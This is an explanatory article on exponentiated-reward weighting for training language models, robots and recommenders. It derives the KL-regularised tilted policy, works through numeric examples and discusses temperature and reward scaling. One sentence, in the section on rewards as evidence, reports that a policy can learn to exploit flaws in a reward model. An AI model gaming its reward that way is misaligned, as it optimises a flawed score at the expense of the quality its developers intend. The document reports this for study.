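# Exponentiated-reward weighting: what a policy learns when samples are weighted by exp(reward)

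## What it means to weight samples by exp(reward)

Exponentiated-reward weighting is a machine-learning technique for improving a system whose outputs are partly random, such as a language model. The system produces a batch of outputs, and a scorer gives each one a score r. Each score is converted to a weight exp(r/β), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r/β, where β is a positive number the developer chooses. The developer can then train the system on its own outputs, counting each in proportion to its weight, or use the weights to pick one output to return without training. The technique developed within reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores instead of correct answers. Much of the early work was on robots, and the technique was later applied to language models and recommender systems.

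### Policies, rewards and distance

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying these probabilities along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs y given a prompt x. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues treated a language model as a policy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a copy of a pretrained model and kept the original for comparison. The original is the reference policy, written π_ref. In exponentiated-reward weighting, the samples usually come from the reference policy, and we measure how far training has moved the model from it.

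The reward r is a number attached to a prompt and an output, and higher means better. For a maths problem or a piece of code, it can come from a verifier, a program that compares the answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. Verifiers often return only 1 or 0. Nobody can write such a program to judge whether a summary is good, so developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts what people would prefer. Ziegler and colleagues showed human labelers four outputs at a time, asked them to pick the best, and trained a network to give the chosen one the highest score. They used about 5,000 such choices for stylistic tasks and 60,000 for summarisation. The resulting score is only a rough stand-in for quality, since the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%.

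Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts and outputs. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log probability of each output given its prompt, and it weights every example equally. Exponentiated-reward weighting uses the same procedure but weights each example by exp(reward).

The last concept we need is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The divergence of a policy from the reference is the average, using the policy's own probabilities, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for each output divided by the reference's. Suppose the only outputs are "yes" and "no", and the reference policy says "yes" half the time while the trained policy says it 90% of the time. The divergence of the trained policy from the reference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5),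 or about 0.37. The order of the distributions matters, because swapping them gives 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times this divergence from the reward during training to keep the policy from producing text that the reward model had not learned to judge. In the style tasks, the labelers judged only style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic by keeping the policy close to the original model.

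### Four steps and one loss

The procedure runs as follows.

1. For each prompt, draw one or more outputs from the reference policy.
2. Score each output with a reward model, a verifier or a person.
3. Turn each score r into a weight exp(r/β).
4. Either train the model on the outputs, multiplying each one's log-likelihood by its weight, or draw one output at random with probability proportional to its weight and return it.

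For the training branch of step 4, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\left(\frac{r_i}{\beta}\right)\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here N is the number of scored samples, and sample i has prompt x_i, output y_i and score r_i. The model's trainable parameters are θ, and π_θ(y_i | x_i) is the probability the model currently assigns to y_i given x_i. The temperature β sets how sharply the weights respond to the scores, with a smaller β making them respond more sharply. The minus sign is there because training software minimises, and the aim is to maximise the weighted log-likelihood. If every weight were 1, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

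The reward only sets a fixed multiplier for each sample. Training doesn't require knowing how the reward would change if the output changed slightly, so the reward can come from anything that returns a number, including a database of old customer ratings.

If three replies to one prompt score 1, 2 and 4, and β is 1, their weights are 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6. The best reply carries 84% of the total weight, the middle one 11% and the worst 4%. In the selection branch, these percentages are the probabilities of returning each reply. Adding c to a reply's score multiplies its weight by exp(c/β), whatever the original score. At β = 1, one extra point multiplies the weight by 2.7.

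If samples are weighted by the score itself, and three replies score 1, 2 and 4, the best reply gets 57% of the weight. Adding 10 points to all three scores, as a switch to another grading scale might do, makes the shares nearly equal, at 30%, 32% and 38%. Under exponential weighting, the same change multiplies all three weights by the same factor, so the shares stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores.

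The weights are also always positive, even when the scores are not. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* that if a bad output gets a negative weight in the loss above, training pushes its log-probability down. Since a logarithm has no lower bound, the loss can keep falling forever without the model getting any better. In *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) add a practical objection from recommender systems. Probability taken away from a film that a user watched goes to films the user never picked, which on average suit that user less.

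A drawback of positive weights is that even the reply that scored 1 pushes the model slightly towards producing it. Its probability falls only because the better replies have larger weights and the probabilities must sum to one. If every sample for a prompt is poor, the model trains on poor samples. With unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to fit them, training converges to the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to one, called the tilted policy.

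### How the exponential got in

Weighting samples by their payoff predates the exponential form. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule Hinton had proposed in 1989. They showed that under certain conditions the rule is guaranteed to raise the average payoff, even when it changes the parameters by a large amount. Gradient methods normally give no such guarantee for large steps. The proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximization, a statistical method from 1977 that alternates between weighting each data point and refitting the model to the weighted data.

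That mapping treats rewards as if they were probabilities, up to a scale factor, so they have to be positive. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) trained robot arms with a reward equal to minus a quadratic penalty on the motor commands. This reward has no lower limit, so adding a constant could not make it always positive. They used an exponential instead, which turns any score into a positive number while keeping the order. (The printed formula is τ exp(−τr), so r acts there as a penalty, and τ is the inverse of a temperature.) The exponential also gave them a parameter to adjust. They let the data reset τ at every round, which made learning about four times faster in a small one-dimensional example. In simulation, a three-jointed arm learned motor commands almost identical to the analytically optimal ones after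 about two hours of training. A seven-jointed arm followed its path nearly as well after six hours, with commands somewhat further from the optimum.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that a transformation of this kind can change which policy is optimal, contrary to what Peters and Schaal claimed. The 2021 convergence proof therefore covers only positive rewards without any exponential, and only the idealised case in which the policy can take any form. It does not guarantee convergence for exp(r/β).

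Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) gave a better reason for the exponential in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. They worried that a policy chosen purely for its observed returns will overfit, for instance by avoiding any situation in which the robot happened to try only bad actions. So they maximised expected reward under a cap on the KL divergence between the behaviour of the new policy and the data already collected. The exponential weighting follows from solving this problem, and its temperature is the Lagrange multiplier for the cap. The exponent uses the reward plus the estimated value of the next situation minus the estimated value of the current one, because a robot's action also affects what it can do afterwards.

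In the same paper, the method had to choose among stored strokes in a simulated table-tennis task, and its success depended on the starting policy. Starting from a policy that succeeded about 24% of the time, it could stall early at around 39%, while from a better start it reached up to 59%. This is as one would expect, since reweighting can only promote actions that the robot has tried.

Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, applied exponential reward weighting to speech recognition and translation without a reference policy. Each training example had a correct sentence, and the reward r of any other sentence was minus its edit distance from the correct one, which is the number of word or symbol changes needed to get from one to the other. They drew sentences with probability proportional to exp(r/β) and trained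 the model on them with the ordinary likelihood loss. In practice, they chose how many edits to make, with a penalty on large numbers, and then made the edits at random.

They chose the exponential because the resulting distribution is also the optimum of a standard reinforcement-learning objective, expected reward plus a bonus for keeping the outputs varied. Training by likelihood aims for the same optimum but is easier, because the samples come from a fixed distribution instead of from a model that shifts as it learns. A model with random initial parameters also gets useful examples from the first step, where reinforcement learning would mostly see failures. Surprisingly, the best results came at temperatures where the model rarely saw the original correct sentence. An obvious limitation is that the method requires a known correct answer and a way to sample around it.

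In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) returned to control problems and subtracted a baseline from the return in the exponent, making the weight exp((return − baseline)/β). The baseline is the return that a second network predicts for the current situation, and the difference is called the advantage. An action that earns 9 where 9 is usual now gets a weight of 1, as does one that earns 2 where 2 is usual. Without the baseline, actions in favorable situations would outweigh good actions in hard ones. The baseline comes from maximizing improvement over the policy that collected the data, instead of maximizing return, and the experiments showed that it was crucial to performance. Peng and colleagues also found that a constant β works well enough, so they didn't need the adaptive schemes of the earlier papers, and they capped very large weights.

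### Language models and recommenders

Recent papers mostly use this weighting because it is simple. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a language model against a reward model, may require running four networks together: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a critic that predicts rewards. Du and colleagues replace this with a weighted fine-tuning loss. Their weights differ slightly from the ones above because they treat the replies in a batch as uniform draws rather than draws from the reference policy, so they multiply exp(r/β) by the reference policy's probability for the reply. In tests on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, they found performance competitive with other alignment methods. However, they report the results partly in reward scores, the kind of quantity the training is meant to raise.

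Chidambaram and colleagues at Stanford, Meta and Netflix apply the loss above, unchanged, to recommenders. The prompt is a user's history, the output is the next item the user chose, and the reward is the user's rating or other feedback. There is no sampling step because the logs already exist. Whatever process produced the logs serves as the reference policy, and the developers never need to know its probabilities.

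This paper also compares exponential weighting with weighting by the plain reward. On three public datasets of film and book ratings, it measured both against a model that only imitates users, using a score that is higher when the item the user chose ranks near the top of the list. Exponential weighting improved on imitation by 12.3%, 9.1% and 8.5%, and linear weighting by 10.2%, 5.4% and 6.4%. The exponential version therefore scored only about 2 to 3.5% higher than the linear one, and it had a temperature to tune, which the linear version did not. Most of the benefit on the public data came from using the ratings at all. On Netflix's own data, the exponential version scored more than double the linear one. This was the only dataset of the four on which the exponential itself made a large difference, and outsiders cannot rerun the test because the data are proprietary.

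## Working out which policy the weights aim at

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the best response is also the rarest. A policy that maximised only reward would always choose the fourth response. Exponential weighting at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.32, 0.31, 0.13 and 0.25, so the worst response is still the most common. At β = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.86.

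Two short derivations give these numbers. The first gives the policy that weighted training approaches for any choice of samples and weights. The second gives the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. The two policies are the same when the samples come from the reference policy and the weights are exp(r/β).

### The sampler times the weight

If we draw 1,000 responses from the reference policy, about 700 will be the first response, 250 the second, 40 the third and 10 the fourth. At β = 1 their weights are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 54.6, and multiplying the counts by the weights gives 700, 680, 296 and 546. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its data, so weighted fine-tuning teaches it the weighted frequencies. Dividing the four weighted counts by their total, 2,221, gives the probabilities above. The ten copies of the best response make up 1% of the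 samples but about a quarter of the weighted total.

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove the general version. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers.) Let q be the sampler, meaning whatever policy or dataset supplies the outputs, and let w be any non-negative weight. With unlimited samples for one prompt, the training loss is

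$$L(\theta) = -\sum_y q(y)\,w(y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Write w̄ for the average weight, which is the sum of q(y)w(y) over all outputs, and define a new distribution

$$\tilde\pi(y) = \frac{q(y)\,w(y)}{\bar w}$$

This sums to one, so it is a proper policy. Replacing q(y)w(y) in the loss with w̄ times π̃(y) gives

$$L(\theta) = -\bar w \sum_y \tilde\pi(y)\log \pi_\theta(y) = \bar w\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\tilde\pi)\big]$$

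Here H(π̃) is the entropy of π̃, a measure of how spread out it is. H(π̃) and w̄ depend on the sampler and the weights but not on the model's parameters θ, so training can reduce only the KL divergence, which is zero only when the model equals π̃. Weighted fine-tuning therefore fits the model to π̃, the policy proportional to q times w.

The target policy depends only on the product of each sample's probability under the sampler and its weight, so a developer can move the exponential between them. Norouzi and colleagues put all of it into the sampler and gave every sample the same weight.

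Multiplying all the weights for one prompt by the same number also leaves the target unchanged, because w̄ is multiplied by that number too and the two cancel. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, as Peng and colleagues did, therefore doesn't change which output the model should prefer for a given prompt, but it does change how much each prompt counts relative to the others. With plain exp(r/β) weights, the average weight w̄ is the normaliser Z, which in the example is 34.5 at β = 0.5. A prompt on which every response scores 0 has Z = 1, so the example prompt counts about 35 times as much in the loss.

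The identity also holds for losses other than log-likelihood and for outputs longer than a single reply. *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (2026) gives the same result for flow matching, a regression loss for training generators that turn noise into outputs. *DRIFT* (2026) applies the exponential version to multi-turn conversations, with one reward per conversation.

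### The optimum with a KL penalty

Now set the weights aside and ask which policy maximises the KL-regularised objective. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), since the logarithm and the exponential cancel. Substituting this lets the two sums merge into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

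This would be −β times a KL divergence, except that the denominator doesn't sum to one. It sums to the normaliser Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's outputs. Dividing by Z gives the tilted policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

Putting Z times π* in the denominator, and taking Z out of the logarithm, leaves

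$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The tilted policy π* is therefore the unique maximiser, and the best achievable value is β log Z.

At β = 1, the example has Z = 2.22 and log Z = 0.80 (logarithms are natural throughout). The tilted policy has an average reward of 1.56 and a KL divergence of 0.76 from the reference policy, and the difference is 0.80, which matches log Z. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.37 and no KL penalty, so training can improve this objective by at most 0.43 at this temperature. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives the formula for this relationship, in which β log Z equals the average reward under the reference policy plus β times the KL divergence of the reference from the tilted policy.

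The algebra gives the answer but doesn't make it obvious why an exponential appears. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same policy by calculus, which makes the reason clearer. At the maximum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be equal for all outputs. If one output had a higher value than another, moving a little probability towards it would raise the objective. In the example at β = 1, the tilted policy makes the fourth response 24.6 times as likely as before, and 4 − log 24.6 = 0.80. It cuts the first response to 45% of its old probability, and 0 − log 0.45 = 0.80 as well. Because the penalty depends on the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), one extra point of reward multiplies that ratio by another exp(1/β).

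If the reference policy gives an output zero probability, the tilted policy does too. No finite reward can change this, because the penalty for producing that output is infinite.

The tilted policy is the reference times exp(r/β), and training on reference samples with weight exp(r/β) fits exactly that product, by the identity from the previous part. Weighted fine-tuning and KL-regularised reinforcement learning therefore have the same target, but the weighted loss reduces KL(π* ‖ π_θ), while reinforcement learning on the objective above reduces KL(π_θ ‖ π*). Both divergences reach zero at the tilted policy if the model can represent it. If it can't, the two methods may lead to different policies, and Shu and colleagues point out that a low weighted loss then doesn't guarantee a high value of J.

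The match also holds only for weights on whole outputs. Many methods score each token by its advantage, the expected final reward after choosing that token minus the expected reward before the choice. Zhang shows that tilting each next-token distribution by the exponential of this advantage generally gives a different policy over complete responses than weighting whole outputs does. Each step has its own normaliser, and the two policies agree only if these normalisers have the same product for every response.

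### What other weights cost

Since J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), a policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy π*. For a weighting rule with target π̃, the shortfall is β KL(π̃ ‖ π*). Shu and colleagues stress that more data and better optimisation can't reduce this shortfall, because they only bring the model closer to the wrong target.

These are the targets for the four responses. Every row uses samples from the reference policy except the last, which shows plain reward maximisation.

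| Weight on each sample | Target for responses 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average reward | KL from reference | Value lost at β = 1 | Value lost at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.70, 0.25, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.40 |
| Filtering: 1 if r ≥ 2, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Raw reward: r | 0, 0.68, 0.22, 0.11 | 1.54 | 1.29 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| exp(r/β) with β = 1 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.13, 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.59 |
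| exp(r/β) with β = 0.5 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.86 | 3.63 | 3.72 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Everything on the best response | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.00 | 4.61 | 1.40 | 0.07 |

Raw-reward weights and exponential weights at β = 1 give almost the same average reward, 1.54 and 1.56. But the raw-reward target is much further from the reference policy, because it removes the first response entirely and moves most of that probability to a response whose reward is only 1. At β = 1, the raw-reward target has a value of 0.25, below the untrained model's 0.37.

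Filtering has a different weakness. It gives all the surviving responses equal weight, so they keep their old proportions. The response that scores 2 was four times as common as the one that scores 4, and training doesn't change that ratio.

Shu and colleagues sort published methods in the same way. ReST keeps outputs above a score threshold, so it fits the filtered policy. Refit weights logged data by raw reward, so it fits the logging policy times the reward. The losses look alike in code but produce different policies, even if no one has made a mistake.

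How much should a developer care about this loss? It is a loss on the KL-regularised objective, and it matters only to someone who wants that objective. Take an example from the same paper, in which a model answers a question correctly half the time and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Raw-reward weighting produces a policy that is always correct. The tilted policy at β = 1 is correct 73% of the time, and by its standard the perfect policy has overshot and lost 0.31. If the checker is reliable and the developer only wants correct answers, it is hard to see what they have lost. The penalty is worth paying for if the reward is an imperfect stand-in, or if the reference policy has qualities the reward doesn't measure, such as fluent and varied text. Lowering β also narrows the gap, and in the table plain maximisation loses only 0.07 at β = 0.5. (In single training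 runs on maths problems, Shu and colleagues did get higher accuracy from exponential weights than from raw rewards, which the value formula alone doesn't predict.)

The exponential form also depends on using KL as the measure of distance. *Fenchel Tilting* (Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov, 2026) derives the best weights for other penalties, for use in training image and molecule generators. One alternative, the Pearson penalty, is half the average squared difference between the ratio π/π_ref and 1. The best ratio is then linear in the reward r, equal to 1 + (r − ν)/α, except that it is zero where this expression would be negative. Here α is the strength of the penalty and ν is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

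Raw-reward weighting is a special case. If rewards are never negative, and α and ν both equal the average reward under the reference policy, the formula reduces to the reward divided by its average. Raw-reward weighting therefore also solves a regularised problem, but with a penalty that few people would choose. The penalty's strength equals the model's average reward on each prompt, 0.37 in the example, so it is weakest on the prompts where the model does worst. With exp(r/β), the developer sets one strength for all prompts.

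### Samples from another source

So far we have assumed that the samples come from the reference policy. They often come from other sources, such as human writers, a stronger model or an old checkpoint, and even routine data cleaning can change the sampler.

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 responses to the example prompt and removes the duplicates. This leaves one copy of each of the four responses, so the sampler is now uniform, with q = 0.25 for each. Applying exp(r/β) at β = 1 gives a target of 0.02, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.83. The best response ends up with 83% of the probability instead of 25%, although the temperature hasn't changed. The value lost is 0.86, twice as much as from not training at all.

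The identity shows what went wrong. The target is q times exp(r/β), so the deduplicated data tilt the uniform distribution instead of the reference policy. To restore the intended target, the weight has to include a correction for the sampler:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{q(y)}\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Multiplying this by q cancels the q in the denominator and leaves π_ref exp(r/β), as required. In the deduplicated example, the corrected weights are 2.8, 2.7, 1.2 and 2.2. The best response has a smaller weight than the worst one because the dataset contains it 25 times as often as the reference policy would produce it. Shu and colleagues prove that these are the only weights that work, apart from a constant factor for each prompt. The sampler must also be able to produce every response that the target policy can produce. Shu and colleagues warn that rules for filtering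 or dynamically choosing samples, which developers tend to treat as ways to save computing time, change the policy that training fits unless the weights compensate.

The extra factor in Du and colleagues' weights is this correction for a uniform sampler. Shu and colleagues list the method among those that miss the target because it trains on a fixed dataset.

The correction requires the probability the sampler gave each output, which nobody knows for text by human writers. Even when both policies are models, the ratio of their probabilities can become extreme over a long output, because it is a product of one ratio per token. Developers then usually cap the ratios, and Zhang notes that this biases the update.

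Another option is to keep the weights simple and change the reference. Zhang considers agent training, where a single attempt can take minutes and workers keep generating with old copies of the model during training. The KL penalty there measures distance from the copy that produced each sample, so the sampler q is the reference policy by definition, and the target is q exp(r/β)/Z with no ratio in the weights. Chidambaram and colleagues did the same with recommender logs. The drawback is that the reference is no longer a fixed model that somebody chose and tested. If the sampler is a later version of the policy, it may already be tilted toward higher reward, and the new weights tilt it again.

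### Rewards as evidence

The formula for the tilted policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to sum to one. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and Z is the normalizing constant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that Bayesian inference is the right way to think about training language models on preferences.

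One interpretation uses a yes-or-no variable for whether an output counts as optimal, and defines the probability of "yes" as exp(r), with β = 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward must be zero or negative. The interpretation is literally true if r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, because exp(r) is then that probability. The tilted policy is then what the reference policy would write, given that the text is inoffensive.

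Other rewards need some adjustment. In the four-response example, subtracting 4 from every reward makes them all zero or negative and leaves the target unchanged. The probabilities of "yes" are then 0.018, 0.050, 0.135 and 1. If we draw responses from the reference policy, keep each with its probability of "yes", and discard the rest, the kept responses follow the tilted policy exactly. About one draw in 25 is kept. *BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) also starts from this kind of conditioning, but trains a model to imitate the kept responses because rejecting so many draws takes a lot of compute.

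The Bayesian reading explains why the KL penalty is needed. Korbak and colleagues point out that plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the single best output (or shares it among ties), even if the reward is perfect and the search misses nothing. This distribution collapse, as they call it, would be a failure for a model meant to write varied text. With the penalty, the model learns to match a distribution that retains the original model's variety. They admit in a footnote that in translation or summarisation one may want only the best output, but they think the full distribution is useful there too, for instance to measure the model's uncertainty.

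It also separates choosing a target distribution from deciding how to approximate it, two decisions that reinforcement learning tends to combine. A bad result can come from a poorly chosen target or from a poor fit to a good one, and the remedies differ. Bobrin and colleagues build their method around this separation, computing the weights and freezing them before training starts. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), takes the idea further and treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching.

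The reading doesn't give a reason to believe that exp(r/β) is the right likelihood. Korbak and colleagues call exponentiating the reward the standard approach but mention others. For example, to ban swearing, one can multiply the reference probability by 0 for texts that contain a swear word and by 1 for the rest, which leaves the relative probabilities of clean texts unchanged.

Pandey and colleagues offer a better argument for the exponential. Developers commonly train reward models on pairwise choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a strength g and defines the probability that people prefer response i to response j as g_i/(g_i + g_j). In training, g is exp(r/γ), where γ is a scale the developer sets. If a response's strength is proportional to the probability that it is good, Bayes' rule gives exactly the tilted policy, with β equal to γ.

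That condition is strong. At γ = 1, a gap of 2 points between the third and fourth responses means that people prefer the fourth 88% of the time. Under the condition, the fourth must also be 7.4 times as likely to be good. But people can strongly prefer one of two good responses, and pairwise choices alone can't show whether both were good.

Suppose the same four scores came from a classifier that judges responses one at a time, and each score was the log-odds that the response is good. The probabilities of being good would be 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98, and Bayes' rule would give target probabilities of 0.61, 0.32, 0.06 and 0.02. The best response would rise from 1% to just under 2%, whereas exponential weighting raises it to 25%. The two calculations use the same prior and scores, and differ only in what a score is assumed to mean. Fan uses the more careful term "pseudo-likelihood" for exp(r/β),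 because in general it isn't the probability of anything that someone observed.

Bayes' rule doesn't protect against a bad score, because it updates on whatever evidence it is given. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model. They also note that their account doesn't yet explain why the average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

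The temperature β is another difficulty. Under the Bradley–Terry argument, it should equal the scale used to train the reward model, yet developers routinely adjust it to get the behaviour they want. Halving β squares the likelihood, which counts the same evidence twice. In the example, this raises the best response from 25% to 86%. Doubling every reward has the same effect. Korbak and colleagues say their perspective so far offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

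## Choosing the reward scale and the temperature

The weight exp(r/β) depends on the reward and the temperature only through their ratio, so a value such as β = 0.1 means little until we know how far apart the rewards usually are. A checker that returns 0 or 1 needs a very different temperature from a reward model whose scores run from −5 to 5.

### Which changes to the reward matter

As the previous section showed, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the tilted policy. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this. At the optimum, r − β log(π/π_ref) must be equal for all outputs to the same prompt, so the method trains the model to reduce the variance of this quantity across several of those outputs. Adding a constant doesn't affect the variance, so the method never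 has to compute Z.

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards does change how much that prompt counts in a weighted loss. At β = 0.5, adding three points multiplies the prompt's weights by about 400. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that pairwise choices determine only the differences between a reward model's scores for the same prompt. Adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the data equally well, so which prompts dominate the loss could depend on an accident of reward-model training. Shu and colleagues avoid this by dividing each weight by the prompt's Z, which makes the average weight 1 on every prompt.

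Multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k, so a developer who rescales the rewards has to rescale the temperature too.

Other changes alter the target even if they keep the rewards in the same order, because exponential weighting also depends on the gaps between rewards. Suppose a new reward model scores the four responses from the earlier example 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 4. At β = 1, the fourth response gets 11% of the probability instead of 25%. Best-of-n, which draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score, depends only on the order of the scores. With n = 100, it returns the fourth response 63% of the time under either set of scores.

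### Four kinds of reward

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, every failure has weight 1 and every pass has weight a = exp(1/β). The exponential only sets the ratio between these two weights, so any rule that gives all passes one weight and all failures a smaller positive weight is equivalent to exponential weighting at some temperature. If the reference policy passes with probability p, the tilted policy passes with probability pa/(1 + p(a − 1)), so the weighting multiplies the odds of passing by a.

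| Pass rate of the reference policy | Target at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Raising a prompt's pass rate from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of passing by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1, so it requires a = 81 and β = 1/log 81, or 0.23. Starting from 1%, reaching 90% requires a = 891 and β = 0.15. For all three pass rates in the table, β = 0.1 is close to keeping only the passes, and lowering it further changes little. No temperature makes elegant solutions more likely relative to clumsy ones if both pass, because all passes keep their old proportions. Developers should also check how passes and failures are coded, because using +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 doubles the reward gap, which squares a.

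In the standard Bradley–Terry model for reward models trained on pairwise choices, each response has strength exp(r) (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), so the odds that people prefer response i to response j are exp(r_i − r_j). This makes β = 1 interpretable, because at that temperature the tilted policy multiplies the probability of i relative to j by those odds. If 75% of people prefer one summary to another, the odds are 3 to 1, so the policy triples the preferred summary's probability relative to the other's.

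At β = 0.5 the factor is 9, as if 90% of people had preferred it. At β = 0.1 it is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes values of 0.1 and lower as common in fine-tuning language models. At such temperatures, the target weights a response preferred by a modest majority as if almost everyone had preferred it. A low temperature therefore implies great confidence in the reward model, though this doesn't make β = 1 the best choice.

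Tasks with many steps often give a reward at each step, so the exponent contains their sum. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) starts from a likelihood of this form for robot control. Suppose one way of walking earns 0.01 more per step than another. At β = 1, the tilt favours it by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps and about 22,000 over 1,000 steps, so a temperature tuned on short episodes can make the weighting far too sharp on long ones. Discounting, which counts later rewards for less, limits this growth.

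Sums cause a further problem when outputs for the same prompt differ in length. If a scorer gives every sentence about half a point, a ten-sentence reply gets 5 and a four-sentence reply gets 2, and at β = 1 the tilt favours the longer one by a factor of about 20 because of its length alone. Subtracting half a point per sentence removes this preference. Unlike the harmless shift described earlier, this subtraction changes the target, because it takes more from long replies than from short ones.

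The fourth kind is a score standardised within a group. The developer draws several outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, do this before exponentiating, for image generators and robot policies, so that results depend less on each evaluator's scale. They also apply it to pass/fail rewards.

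With pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the pass rate in the group, so the gap between a pass and a failure becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)). With eight samples, the gap is 3.0 standard deviations when one passes and 2.0 when four pass. At β = 1, a pass has 21 times the weight of a failure in the first group and 7.4 times in the second. Seven passes give the same factor of 21 as one, so standardising gives passes the most weight relative to failures when either is rare. The factor for a single pass also grows with the number of samples. Among 64 samples, a single pass is 8.1 standard deviations above the failures and has about 3,200 times the weight of each.

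A stronger tilt towards rare successes may be welcome, but the nominal β no longer determines how strong the tilt is. Standardising also tilts a group whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point as strongly as one whose scores differ by ten points. Ma and colleagues skip groups in which all rewards are nearly equal, which removes the worst cases.

### Transforming the scores first

At the top of the Bradley–Terry scale, exponentiating the scores can give very different weights to responses of nearly equal quality. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that people prefer to a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. The odds are 99 and 999, so at β = 1 the second gets about ten times the weight of the first. If the reference response was already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

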